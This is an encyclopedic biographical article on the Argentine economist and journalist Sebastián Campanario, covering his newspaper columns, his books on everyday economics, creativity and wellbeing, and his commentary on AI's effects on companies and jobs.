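# Sebastián Campanario: career of an Argentine economist and journalist

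## Economics training and newspaper work up to 2012

Sebastián Campanario is an Argentine economist who has made his career in journalism. He writes Alter Eco, a column in the Sunday economics supplement of the Buenos Aires newspaper La Nación, and has written several popular books. Readers today may associate him with innovation or artificial intelligence, but he came to those subjects from everyday economics, writing that applies economic reasoning and research to ordinary life instead of to inflation, budgets or exchange rates.

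Campanario worked for two newspapers, Clarín and La Nación. Roberto Noble founded Clarín in 1945, and it became Argentina's best-selling daily, with a broad popular readership. Bartolomé Mitre, a former president, founded the more conservative La Nación in 1870.

### Training and the Clarín years

Campanario has a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Buenos Aires and another in journalism from TEA, a journalism school in the same city, according to *Sebastián Campanario*, a profile by Experiencias, a speakers' agency that offers him for hire. The profile also lists graduate studies at Columbia University and Florida International University but names no degree or subject, so these could be anything from a short course to a master's. It gives no dates for his studies and leaves out his first jobs. Promotional biographies like this one usually rest on what their subjects supply,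 which makes it a reasonable source for the names of his universities but a poor one for its claim that his media career has been "highly influential".

According to the agency Experiencias, he worked at Clarín for more than a decade and made his name with a column called "Economía insólita" (roughly "unusual economics"). The agency doesn't say when he started or left, but he was still writing for the paper at the end of April 2012. If he worked there without a break until that year, he must have joined by about 2002.

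Everyday economics had an international market in those years. Tim Harford's *The Undercover Economist*, which sold more than half a million copies, starts with buying a cup of coffee and goes on to city traffic. A driver who joins a crowded road pays for fuel and loses some time, but also delays everyone behind. Economists call that delay an externality, a cost that one person creates and others bear, and a traffic jam illustrates the idea without equations. Such examples suit newspapers, but an amusing one can persuade readers of more than the research behind it supports.

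Campanario also wrote a book in this vein, *La economía de lo insólito*. Experiencias lists it among his "bestsellers" under the English title *The Economics of the Unusual*, but gives no publisher, year or sales figure. The book probably grew out of the Clarín column, since their titles are so similar.

### A column from April 2012

In *The Game of Craziness Has Arrived on the Market*, Campanario (2012) discussed the causes of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Clarín published the column on 30 April 2012.

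He opened with a joke that the Argentine economist Roberto Frenkel likes to borrow from a Mexican song, in which Rosita was lucky on the day they killed her because only one of the six bullets that hit her was fatal. Frenkel uses the verse to illustrate the problem of multiple causes in a complex system such as an economy. Several things go wrong together, and it is hard to isolate a single cause because nobody can run the same years again without one of them.

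Campanario then described two attempts to find the culprit anyway. Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, and Robert Merton, a Nobel laureate, had proposed a public body for investigating financial collapses, on the model of the American board that works out why aircraft crash. The other attempt was a game. The magazine of the University of Chicago's economics faculty asked Allen Sanderson, a professor there and a basketball fan, to set up 16 explanations of the crisis as a knockout tournament, like the annual college basketball championship that Americans call March Madness. Sanderson sorted them into four groups:

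- Wall Street, which included moral hazard and excessive pay for bank executives
- Washington, with the incompetence of the Republicans and then of the Democrats
- Main Street, with the debts of the American middle class and demographic problems
- economists' own mistakes, with entries for forecasters, rating agencies and fanatical academic schools

Students and professors of economics voted out the explanations one by one, and moral hazard won. Moral hazard occurs when someone takes excessive risks knowing that insurance will cover the cost. For example, a bank that expects a government rescue can keep the profits of a reckless loan and leave the losses to taxpayers.

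Campanario found this verdict hard to accept. He pointed out that scholars still disagree about the causes of the Great Depression. He also cited the narrative fallacy, which Nassim Nicholas Taleb describes in *The Black Swan* as people's tendency, because they are used to stories, to want a great cause for every great event. He ended with a line from the Uruguayan songwriter Jorge Drexler blaming the state of the world on certainties.

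Campanario did no original research here. He used other people's ideas, some from academic economics and some from popular songs, to lead readers interested in the basketball to question claims about causation. Their doubt is reasonable, up to a point. A knockout vote has to produce one winner, so it cannot record the view that moral hazard, household debt and bad ratings did the damage jointly. It also counts opinions rather than measuring how much each factor contributed. But the column's own argument is weak too. People's liking for single-cause stories explains why they would believe a false one, but it doesn't show that this one is false. An unsettled argument about the 1930s is also little evidence about 2007.

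The website Watching America published an English translation beside the Spanish text, but it misidentifies the air-crash investigators as the Federal Transit Administration, describes them as good at explaining "natural disasters", and garbles the sentence in which Campanario rejects the tournament's result.

### The move to La Nación

*Ligero, pero no light* (roughly "light, but not lite"), La Nación's review of his next economics book, places him first at Clarín and "now" at La Nación with Alter Eco. The book is dated 2012, and the reviewer remarked on its summery timing, which in Argentina suggests December or later. He therefore probably changed papers between May 2012 and early 2013, but neither the reviewer nor the speakers' agency gives an exact date.

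The new column's name is a pun on "alter ego" and *economía*. Judging by how La Nación introduced him, its purpose was to continue his work at Clarín of bringing economic questions to general readers. The April piece, in which he drew on other people's research and distrusted neat answers, is in that sense a fair guide to what he brought to the new column.

### *Otra vuelta a la economía*

The book under review was *Otra vuelta a la economía* ("Another Turn Around Economics"), which Campanario wrote with Martín Lousteau. Sudamericana published it in Buenos Aires. Consejo Salta's library entry for the book lists 317 pages, while the review lists 320.

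Lousteau was much better known than Campanario. The Buenos Aires Times' *Martín Lousteau* (2021) identifies him as a former economy minister under President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner and, later, ambassador to the United States under her successor, Mauricio Macri. As minister in 2008 he issued Resolution 125, a new scale of taxes on grain exports, which set off a long and bitter conflict between the government and farmers. He had also written about everyday economics in an earlier book, *Economia 3D*. Bookshare's synopsis lists its subjects as banks, money and happiness, the economics of sex and sport, and the unconscious mental habits that shape decisions. La Nación's heading presented the new book as Lousteau's, "written with" Campanario.

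The book has ten chapters, each divided into several short parts, and the authors draw on experts from economics and other disciplines, especially psychology. Campanario also consulted widely for his book on creativity, *Ideas in the Shower* (Penguin Random House, 2014). La Nación's reviewer warned readers who wanted short-term forecasts to stay away from the earlier book.

One of the arguments concerns which inventions have done people the most good. The publisher's blurb, which Consejo Salta reproduces, suggests the washing machine as a contender, and the authors went on to play down the importance of the internet boom. Ha-Joon Chang had already argued that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet has, in a book first published in English in 2010 and in Spanish as *23 cosas que no te cuentan sobre el capitalismo*. Such a claim rests on the time saved. Washing by hand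 took many hours a week, nearly all of them women's, and the machine freed those hours for paid work or schooling, which changed family incomes and family life. A faster way to send a message saves much less time when the telegraph and the telephone already exist. The obvious objection is that by 2012 the washing machine had had most of a century to show its effects, while the public internet had had about twenty years. The position was a sceptical one for a writer who would later specialise in new technology.

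Another group of arguments comes from the economics of happiness, a field that relies heavily on surveys in which people rate how satisfied they are with their lives. Lousteau and Campanario asked at what age happiness peaks, and they argued that having children does not always make people happier. Even if parents in a survey report no more satisfaction than people without children, the two groups differ in many other ways, such as age and income, so the comparison doesn't show how a child would affect a particular couple. They seem to have known about this problem. By La Nación's account, they admitted that in many cases happiness research "se pasó de rosca" (went too far, like an overtightened screw).

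They also advise taking short holidays instead of long ones. The usual argument is that people get used to pleasant surroundings, so the tenth day at the beach adds less than the second. Someone who splits three weeks into three trips gets three beginnings and looks forward to a holiday three times. But they also pay three sets of fares, and some people need a week to stop thinking about work.

The book's macroeconomic arguments were closer to the Argentine news. The authors warned that countries like Argentina had come to the end of the easy growth from ploughing new land. A country can increase its harvest for years by farming more land, without raising the yield per hectare, but the good land eventually runs out, and further growth has to come from producing more with what is already there.

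They also argued that a country cannot compete on a devalued currency alone. Suppose, for example, that a factory pays a worker 4,000 pesos a month when a dollar costs 4 pesos, so the wage is 1,000 dollars. If the dollar rises to 5 pesos, the same wage costs 800 dollars, and the factory can undercut its foreign rivals. But imported fuel and machinery now cost more pesos, and so does food that farmers could sell abroad. Prices rise and workers ask for higher wages. Once the wage reaches 5,000 pesos, it costs the factory 1,000 dollars again, and the country still has bad roads and expensive credit. Lousteau and Campanario therefore argued that a cheap currency will fail unless the country first corrects its internal weaknesses. La Nación's reviewer thought the description fitted Argentina "without doubt".

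Economists disagree about how much weight to put on that condition. Frenkel, the source of the song about Rosita, has long argued that a stable and competitive exchange rate helps a developing country grow because it gives new exporters time to establish themselves. The two positions are compatible if the currency stays cheap long enough for firms to become more productive. They differ on whether it can stay cheap that long in Argentina, where wages and prices rise so quickly after the dollar does.

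The first of two complaints from La Nación's reviewer was that a book that sets out to provoke risks making blunt claims without enough explanation, although the reviewer thought good writing and an interesting approach made up for this. The book's treatment of the United States seems to be an example. According to the review, the authors held that Americans live far beyond what they produce, and that this led to the crisis that began in 2008. Overspending may well have contributed, but Campanario had warned Clarín's readers in April about explaining a big event by a single big cause. The reviewer may, however, have simplified the book's argument.

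The reviewer's second complaint was that it is sometimes unclear which of the two authors is speaking, a problem the reviewer called "doble comando", the Argentine term for the dual controls in a driving-school car. This matters more than in most co-written books, because a judgement on farm exports or the exchange rate reads differently coming from the minister who signed Resolution 125 than from a newspaper columnist. The reviewer acknowledged that their different backgrounds gave the book variety.

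However, the reviewer praised Lousteau and Campanario for being willing to doubt their own ideas, and sometimes laugh at them, and for citing sources who did not necessarily agree with them. The reviewer thought citing such sources should be normal among Argentine non-fiction writers but often is not.

This review appeared in the newspaper Campanario wrote for. The reviewer was open about the connection, mentioning Alter Eco and saying that he had gone into journalism "successfully". This makes the praise slightly less credible than it would be from a rival paper, and the two complaints slightly more so.

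## From economics to creativity, innovation and trends after 2012

Two years after his book with Lousteau, Campanario published *Ideas en la ducha* ("Ideas in the Shower"), a guide to becoming more creative. His later books are about lifelong learning, technology, health and life after 50. They still use some economic vocabulary, but economics is no longer the main subject.

Campanario's change of subject was less abrupt than it looks from the titles of his books. His writing on everyday economics had already covered psychology, including surveys of happiness and people's weakness for stories with a single cause. Penguin Random House also made an economic case for the new book, presenting the ability to innovate as the most important competitive advantage for people and companies today. His enthusiasm for new technology in the later books is harder to reconcile with his earlier work, because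 he and Lousteau had played down the internet boom in 2012. Neither his publisher nor La Nación explains why he changed subject.

Campanario has also written about public administration. An essay collection on the Argentine government's website includes his "El ministerio de los detalles" ("The Ministry of Details"), which is about two pages long, alongside pieces by the economist Rafael Di Tella and the political scientist Andrés Malamud. The title resembles a proposal by Rory Sutherland, a British advertising executive, for a ministry of detail that would look for cheap changes with large effects. If Campanario took the idea from Sutherland, the essay is close in spirit to Campanario's old column.

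### *Ideas en la ducha*

In *Ideas en la ducha*, Campanario's main claim is that brilliant ideas do not come only to eccentric geniuses, so ordinary people can learn to have more of them. The publisher's description of the 2022 audiobook lists habits that may help: hot showers or baths, long walks, laughing, meditating, daydreaming in a café, drawing one's thoughts and juggling. Campanario also discusses how to stop acting on autopilot, how to arrange the day around one's most inspired hours, and how an idea becomes a big business. He quotes experts in economics, physics, music and neuroscience.

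Whether he is right about geniuses depends on the kind of idea. Psychologists who study creativity usually separate everyday inventiveness, such as improvising a dinner from leftovers, from work that changes a whole field. Nearly everyone manages the everyday kind, and mood and surroundings plausibly affect how often. A small minority of artists and scientists produces a large share of lasting work. A daily walk may give an office worker better ideas without making that worker more likely to produce work of this kind.

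The economic argument has a different problem. A competitive advantage is something a firm does better than its rivals and that they cannot easily copy, but anyone can adopt habits such as taking showers or long walks. If every advertising agency in Buenos Aires sends its staff out for long walks, their campaigns may all improve, which is good for the clients, but no agency gains on the others. The habits could still give a firm a lasting advantage if most of its rivals don't adopt them, or if the hard part is turning ideas into products.

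According to the publisher, "the most recent scientific advances" support the habits. The evidence for walking is fairly good. Marily Oppezzo and Daniel Schwartz of Stanford University published the best-known experiments in 2014, the same year as the book. They asked people, many of them students, to think of new uses for ordinary objects, first while sitting and then while walking on a treadmill, and 81% did better when walking. Practice could explain some of the improvement, so in a second experiment one group sat twice and another walked first. Walking still helped, and the people who had walked first kept some of the benefit once seated. In another experiment, everyone who walked outdoors came up with at least one good and original analogy, compared with half of those who sat inside.

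However, people did slightly worse while walking on the treadmill at problems with only one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" ("cheese"). The sessions also lasted only 5 to 16 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about the long walks that Campanario recommends. Thinking of odd uses for a button is also very different from thinking of a business. The results support walking to come up with many possibilities and sitting down to choose between them.

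The evidence for showers is more indirect, because the experiments did not involve taking one. In 2022 the philosopher Zachary Irving and colleagues published experiments on what they called the shower effect. People thought of uses for a brick or a paperclip, watched a three-minute video and then tried to think of more. Some saw two men folding laundry, and others saw a comic scene from *When Harry Met Sally*. Among those who watched the comic scene, people whose minds wandered more had more creative ideas afterwards. Mind-wandering made no such difference among those who watched the laundry video. Irving and colleagues concluded that daydreaming helps during a mildly absorbing activity, which a shower or a walk may be. But they did not assign people to daydream or not, so inventive people may simply daydream differently.

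Campanario covered the same ground in La Nación. Kerner, in *Tips and tricks for boosting creativity*, summarised an interview that Campanario had done with him about personal rituals for getting ideas. Diego Kerner is the managing partner for Latin America of The Brand Gym, a marketing consultancy, and his advice overlaps with the book's:

- work in blocks of 45 to 60 minutes and always take a break between them
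- change the route to work, read different newspapers and talk to new people
- laugh more, take short naps and avoid heavy food
- calm down before trying to think, because stress puts the mind into escape mode
- find out when ideas usually come, and keep a pen or voice recorder within reach

Kerner conceded that his readers might never be as creative as Einstein, a more modest position than the publisher's and easier to defend. He was less careful in calling Campanario an expert in "neuro-economics", the study of what happens in the brain when people make economic decisions, since Campanario's degrees are in economics and journalism.

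The nap has since had the most interesting tests of any of Kerner's tips. In 2021 Célia Lacaux and colleagues in Paris gave people number problems with a hidden short cut. Of those who dozed lightly during a break, for as little as 15 seconds, 83% found the short cut, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake. The benefit disappeared in people who fell into deeper sleep. In 2025 Anika Löwe and colleagues in Germany gave 90 people a different puzzle with a hidden trick and a 20-minute nap, and found nearly the opposite. Of those who reached deeper sleep, 86% found the trick, compared with 64% of those who only dozed and 56% of those who stayed awake. The researchers in both studies could not control who fell asleep or how deeply. A nap of 15 or 20 minutes still looks like reasonable advice, but nobody yet knows how deep the sleep should be.

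### *Modo esponja*

*Modo esponja* ("Sponge Mode") probably came next, since La Nación lists it after *Ideas en la ducha* when introducing him. The Los Angeles Public Library's catalogue names only Campanario in the author line, but its description also credits Andrei Vazhnov, a Russian-born technologist who had written a book on 3D printing.

In *Modo esponja* ("Sponge Mode"), Campanario and Vazhnov use the title phrase for an attitude of permanent curiosity and learning. They ask how a person can avoid being overwhelmed by news about exponential technologies, a business-writing term for technologies said to improve at a compounding rate, such as AI and biotechnology, and what to do about a career when change is fast and the future very uncertain. They answer with dozens of recent stories and practical examples, and describe a future that has already begun and is unfolding in layers. They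 also describe creativity as "the most human of our skills" and the one that will continue to make the difference.

The faster skills go out of date, the stronger the case for staying curious throughout life rather than learning a trade once at 20 and practising it until retirement. Choosing a restaurant is similar. In a town where the cooks never change, someone who has found a favourite can soon stop trying the others, because there is little left to learn. If the cooks move every few months, last year's favourite may now be bad and a place that was bad may be excellent, so it is worth continuing to try new ones.

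But each experiment uses up a dinner, and some of those dinners will be poor. If the cooks changed every night, a diner would learn nothing useful about tomorrow's meal from tonight's and might as well pick at random. Rapid change therefore favours learning only up to a point. Beyond that, it makes more sense to study things that change slowly, such as statistics or clear writing, than to follow every new tool.

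The image of the sponge is also awkward for a reader who already has too much to read, because a sponge soaks up whatever it touches. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and on that view the scarce skill is ignoring things. Campanario and Vazhnov can reply that they have done the choosing for the reader, as a columnist does every week. The reader then depends on their judgement about which trends matter. Collections of recent stories tend to favour inventions that look promising at the time of writing, and it is easy to forget the ones that later came to nothing.

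The catalogue's description ends with a quote from Juan Pérez calling the book "excellent". The name is the Spanish equivalent of John Smith, so the quote may be leftover placeholder text rather than real praise.

### Wellbeing and life after 50

Campanario extended his interest in trends to health in *El futuro del bienestar* ("The Future of Wellbeing"), published in 2022 by Penguin Random House's Argentine branch. Its topics include gene editing, robotics, psychedelic drugs, mental health, sex technology and artificial intelligence, and he examines how these worldwide trends have reached Argentina. He also draws on what he calls the extreme lessons of the pandemic. Bookshare, a digital library, lists the book under science, self-help, health and medicine, but not under economics or business.

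Campanario's background in economics still shows in the synopsis, which presents wellbeing as a skill that people can train, a scarce good and the engine of this century's economy. The last claim is the boldest. The Global Wellness Institute, an industry body, valued the "wellness economy" at 6.3 trillion dollars in 2023, about 6% of world output, but that figure includes cosmetics, healthy food and some housing, much of which people would buy anyway. Higher spending on wellbeing also does not show that people have more of it.

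One of the book's themes, how to live the second half of life better, became the subject of another, *PROXI +50*. It offers fifty short ideas for people over 50, which the publisher calls "grageas", or sugar-coated pills. They include Stoic philosophy as an aid to decisions, the economics of longer lives, the effect of having a pet, small moments of joy, and treating retirement as "rewiring". In the subtitle listed by Barnes & Noble, they are ideas for the reader's next fifty years, though a 50-year-old in Argentina can expect to live about thirty more.

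Some of the material is familiar from his earlier work. He wants readers to become "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that benefit from shocks, and he had already drawn on Taleb in Clarín in 2012. He also wants them to find happiness without the "hedonic treadmill", psychologists' name for getting used to each improvement in life and needing another. This advice recalls what he said about short holidays in *Otra vuelta a la economía*.

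According to the book's description, it is possible as well as desirable to make the second half of life better than the first. Surveys partly support this. For decades they showed satisfaction in many countries falling from youth to a low point around 50 and then recovering. In 2025 David Blanchflower, Alex Bryson and Xiaowei Xu reported that the peak of unhappiness in middle age had disappeared, and that distress now tends to be highest among the young and to decline with age. The main reason for the change is that young people's mental health has got worse. Because surveys like these compare people of different ages at one moment, researchers would have to follow the same people for decades to know whether the second half of a person's life is happier than the first.

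Campanario has applied a similar argument to business. In a talk about innovation, reported in La Nación's *Las tecnologías del futuro ya existen, pero no están igualmente distribuidas*, he said there was a countertrend towards revitalising people over 40. He complained that public attention goes to millennials and that too much emphasis on entrepreneurs under 35 wastes a lot of wealth.

American data support his claim about entrepreneurs. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2020) used government records to find the ages of company founders. The founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies were 45 on average when they started them. A 50-year-old founder was nearly twice as likely as a 30-year-old to build one of these companies. Older founders usually know an industry and have savings and contacts, which may matter more than youthful energy.

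However, the figures cover only people who started a company. A 50-year-old with a mortgage may not leave a good job without an unusually promising plan, while a 25-year-old can risk trying a weak one, and this would raise the older group's success rate. Showing that wealth is going to waste, as Campanario says, would require knowing how the older founders whom investors turned down would have done with the money. Argentina also has less venture capital and a much less stable economy than the United States, so savings and contacts could matter even more there.

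## Artificial intelligence, public speaking and present work

The talk in which Campanario defended entrepreneurs over 40 was mostly about technology. He gave it at the fourth edition of the business event Negocios del futuro ("Businesses of the Future"). La Nación reported that he called quantum computing, blockchain, biotechnology and artificial intelligence "meteorites" about to wipe out the "dinosaurs", meaning traditional business models. In 2026 he was still speaking and writing about AI, especially its effects on companies and jobs.

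### The "meteorites" talk

La Nación's report of the talk is undated. It introduces him as the author of *Modo esponja* but doesn't mention *El futuro del bienestar*, which came out in 2022, so he probably spoke before then. He also used millennials as his example of young people who get too much attention, which fits the late 2010s better than the 2020s, since the oldest millennials turned 40 in about 2021. If this dating is right, he spoke before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI in most companies meant software that forecast demand or flagged suspicious payments.

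Campanario took his main idea from the science-fiction novelist William Gibson, who said that the future has already arrived but is unevenly distributed. He argued that the four technologies were already here, not five or ten years away, and that the only open question was how soon they would spread.

That question can take decades to settle. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share passed half only around 1920. A factory built around one big steam engine, with shafts and belts running to every machine, gained little from replacing the engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. In 1890 it would have been correct to say that electricity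 was already happening, but a factory owner who ignored it for ten years might have lost very little.

Campanario also said that the future had become harder to predict because exponential trends were starting to connect. He compared business models that combine AI with quantum computing and the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection) to billiard shots off three, four or five cushions. He is right to some extent, because four technologies can be combined in 11 ways, counting pairs, threes and all four together, and five can be combined in 26. But most of those combinations will never make a product, and forecasters can ignore them with little loss of accuracy.

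The word "exponential" does not fit all four of his examples. A technology that improves by 40% a year doubles its performance in about two years and is nearly 29 times better after ten. Computer chips have had long periods of growth like that, and the cost of reading DNA has fallen in a similar way. But Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, can process roughly seven transactions a second on its main network, about as many as when he spoke. Even where the word fits, it describes performance or price, and customers don't necessarily adopt the technology at the same speed.

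Blockchain has also been the weakest of his meteorites. A blockchain is a record of transactions kept jointly by many computers, so that no single company controls it. In 2022 the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced the closure of TradeLens, their blockchain for tracking containers, because too few other firms in the industry had joined. The same month the Australian stock exchange abandoned its plan to settle trades with similar technology and wrote off about 250 million Australian dollars. Companies that already trust a bank or an exchange to keep the records can usually use an ordinary database, which is cheaper. In Argentina, many people do use blockchain to hold digital tokens tied to the dollar as protection against inflation, but those tokens still depend on conventional dollar assets held in reserve.

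He was much closer to the truth about AI. Chegg, an American company that sold homework help, lost almost half of its market value in one day in May 2023 after it said that ChatGPT was slowing its growth, and it cut 45% of its staff in October 2025. Few firms have been hit so directly. Chegg sold written answers, which chatbots also produce, while a supermarket or a bus company can use AI in its office and remain the same kind of business.

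### A "more positive discussion" about jobs

In the same talk, Campanario said that fast change makes many predictions by technology "gurus" obsolete. As an example, he said that people had talked years earlier about the destruction of millions of jobs, but there was now "a more positive discussion" of how AI might affect the labour market.

He may have been thinking of the argument that followed a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. Three years later, Melanie Arntz and colleagues repeated the analysis for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found an average of 9% across 21 of them. The difference came mainly from the method. Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation alike, while Arntz and colleagues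 looked at the tasks that individual workers said they did. These tasks can make a worker harder to replace than others in the same occupation, as with a bookkeeper who spends half the week talking to clients.

The discussion did become more positive, and for a respectable reason, but both figures were estimates of what machines could do, not measurements of jobs lost. Writing, programming and dealing with customers had looked fairly safe, but after 2022 they were among the tasks that AI did best. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Campanario's hopeful example had become outdated as quickly as the gurus' predictions he was criticising, which tends to support his general point.

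Research on AI's effects on work so far is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records and reported in August 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations were not affected in this way. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no effect on pay or hours, ruling out an average effect larger than 1%. Both results can be true if firms keep their current staff and hire fewer beginners. Both are also early, since the American data end in July 2025 and the Danish data in 2024.

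The Spanish research institute Funcas was cautious about wages too. According to its report *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), AI sometimes raises productivity in low-paid services without replacing workers, but it can also make tasks more uniform and hold back pay. Where AI reduces the experience a job requires, more people compete for the work and wages fall. In more complex jobs, wages may rise, but with less net job creation. Funcas expects AI to favour capital and highly qualified workers on the whole, which increases the risk of inequality unless governments respond. Its view is less optimistic than the discussion Campanario described, though it did not predict mass unemployment.

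### Companies and the K-shaped economy

On 26 June 2026 the Mendoza newspaper Diario Uno published an interview with Campanario ahead of his appearance at the Foro Anual AEM, a business forum in the city. In *La IA es una película que recién empieza*, Díaz introduced the interview as an analysis of AI's real impact on organisations that would also debunk myths about the future of employment. The headline quotes Campanario as saying that AI is a film that has just begun and that "the worst scenario is not moving".

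Whether this is good advice for a business depends on how much the business risks by acting on it. A shop that spends a few thousand pesos a month letting its staff try a chatbot risks almost nothing and may learn something, while a company that reorganises a whole department risks much more. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive conceded that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality and said the firm was recruiting people again. Waiting also has advantages, because the price of a given AI capability has been falling fast and a late buyer can copy what worked elsewhere. The best argument for starting early is that staff learn by using the tools, and a firm cannot buy that experience later. This is a reason to run small trials in many parts of the business rather than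 make one large bet.

Five days later, Lanzi (2026) reported in *Economía en forma de K* on how Campanario expected technology to advance over the coming years. The article appeared in Futuria, La Nación's AI section, under a headline about a new gap that AI is creating in companies. In a K-shaped economy, one group moves ahead while another falls behind, like the two arms of the letter. Commentators popularized the phrase in 2020, when office workers and shareholders recovered quickly from the pandemic but waiters and hotel staff did not. It's not clear whether Campanario or a headline writer applied it to companies.

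In a K, one side rises while the other falls, so a widening gap alone is not enough. Suppose two firms each sell 100 million pesos' worth of goods a year, adjusted for inflation. If the one that uses AI grows to 150 million and the other to 110 million, the gap widens but both are better off. In a K, the second firm would drop to 80 million, most likely because the first had taken its customers. This can easily happen when the two compete for the same buyers, as two online shops do, but it is less likely between a software company in Buenos Aires and a plumber in Mendoza.

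The consultancy BCG has made a similar claim about a divide. According to the Argentine business newspaper El Cronista, BCG puts 95% of companies below maturity in AI and warns that those without tangible results must act quickly or be left behind. BCG sells advice on catching up, so it has a reason to make the gap sound urgent. Such comparisons also can't easily show that AI causes the gap, because companies with good managers and plenty of cash tend to adopt new tools first and would probably have pulled ahead anyway. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would need firms that were alike before AI, some of which got access to it earlier for reasons unrelated to how well they were run.

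### The corner kiosk

Campanario returned to the subject of jobs in *La Nación* on Sunday 20 September with *Las mil caras del impacto de la IA en el empleo* (Campanario, 2026), whose subtitle mentions "exocortex, chimeras and the corner kiosk". Exocortex is a science-fiction term for computing outside the skull that extends the brain. The kiosk is the small neighbourhood shop where Argentines buy sweets, cigarettes and cold drinks. The summary under the headline contrasts talk of enlarged brains, and of employees who multiply their productivity by 100, with "99.9%" of the Argentine economy, which is experiencing the transition differently.

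The 99.9% is surely a figure of speech, but the contrast is useful, and arithmetic shows why the hundredfold employee must be rare. If AI makes half of someone's work instantaneous, that person's output only doubles. To increase output 100 times, AI would have to remove 99% of the working time. A programmer who supervises many AI agents might get near that on certain projects. A kiosk owner who spends nine hours of a ten-hour day serving customers and one hour on orders and accounts could gain at most 11%, even if AI did all the paperwork. More than four in ten Argentine workers have informal jobs, and a lot of that work is done by hand or face to face.

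The column's photograph has a more hopeful caption, which describes AI as a possible equaliser in the Latin American labour market, where many people do several jobs at once. Editors often write captions, so the wording may not be Campanario's, but the idea is plausible. A large company has an accountant, a lawyer and a designer, and AI adds a bit to what each knows. Someone who runs a small business alone has to do all three jobs and is probably bad at two of them, so even mediocre help may be worth a lot.

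Experiments give this idea partial support. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents using it resolved 14% more problems an hour on average, but the gain was 34% for new and less skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and in effect passed on their methods.

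A trial with small businesses in Kenya had different results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp, and on average it made no detectable difference to how their businesses performed. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse than similar people without the adviser, seemingly because they asked about much harder problems. This trial is the closer comparison for a kiosk, because a shopkeeper has to decide what to ask and whether to believe the reply, whereas a call-centre agent gets many similar questions that others have already answered well.

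Workers may not welcome AI even where it makes them more equal. If a beginner with a chatbot can do what used to take ten years' practice, the experienced worker loses the extra pay for that experience, and the beginner faces many more competitors. This mechanism explains the falling wages that Funcas described. People who buy the service benefit from lower prices, and a kiosk owner who could never afford a designer may benefit too. Whether AI is an equaliser for Latin American workers depends a good deal on whether they mostly sell or mostly buy such skills.

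### AI risk and regulation

A brief search found nothing by Campanario on catastrophic risk from AI, AI regulation or humans losing control of AI. The search was too limited to show that he has never written about these subjects, and it is not evidence that he has no view on them.

They were in the news while he was writing. Eleven days before his September column, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, with answers of 10%, 20% or far more. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, had drawn wide attention to the debate.

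The dinosaurs facing extinction in his talk were business models, and he was urging their owners to adapt. The image should not be read as a contribution to that discussion. Other speakers at Negocios del futuro discussed AI's faults. In La Nación's *El lado B*, Juan Pablo Rodríguez Varela of the consultancy Accenture called AI "dumb" and algorithms "Machiavellian", and said that because they were still far from working ideally, people could still debate and adjust what they wanted from them.

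### Talks and teaching

Campanario speaks to business audiences, and companies can hire him through the agency Experiencias, which handles the contract, a briefing meeting and the content of the talk. It advertises his "ability to anticipate trends and connect ideas". A speaker in this market has some incentive to tell executives that change is urgent and that they can do something about it. Campanario's advice that "the worst scenario is not moving" fits both messages. That doesn't make it wrong, but the incentive may lead him to understate the case for waiting.

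The agency's profile describes him as a professor of Global Entrepreneurship at the University of Arizona and mentions "various universities" without naming the others. It gives no years and doesn't specify whether he has taught in Tucson, online or through a partner in Argentina. "Professor" may also mislead English-speaking readers, since in Spanish *profesor* can mean anyone who teaches a course, even part-time.

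The same profile describes him as a co-founder of a centre for the study of disruption at Di Tella, a private university in Buenos Aires, and a consultant on the future to the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. It also lists him as a member of the committee that chooses speakers for TEDxRíoDeLaPlata, a conference of short talks in Buenos Aires. These claims don't show how much work he did in each role or whether he still holds any of them.

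The profile also credits him with a Konex Award for science communication in 2017. The Konex Foundation honours a different field each year in a ten-year cycle, and in 2017 it gave diplomas to 100 people in journalism and communication. The award is a better sign of his standing among Argentine journalists than anything a speakers' agency writes about him, although the category is a little surprising for someone who made his name in economics.

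### His present role at La Nación

Campanario still writes for La Nación. The September column ran under his name in the economics section on a Sunday, when the newspaper publishes the supplement that carries Alter Eco. According to Experiencias, he also contributes to Ideas, another of the newspaper's supplements.

Campanario is not the only writer of Alter Eco. La Nación's author page for Alan Daitch, a technology entrepreneur who writes about AI, lists an Alter Eco article on why generalists, curious people and "solopreneurs" (people who run a business alone) have an advantage in the new era. Daitch may have been a guest or a regular alternate.

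It is uncertain whether Campanario is on La Nación's staff. The newspaper prints "LA NACION" beside the names of its own journalists, such as Lanzi, and "PARA LA NACION" ("for La Nación") beside those of outside contributors, such as Daitch. The report of the meteorites talk called Campanario a "periodista de LA NACION", which suggests that he was on the staff, but would also be a natural description of a weekly columnist. By July 2026 the newspaper was introducing him as an economist and innovation specialist, as it would an outside expert, though he could also have been on the staff.
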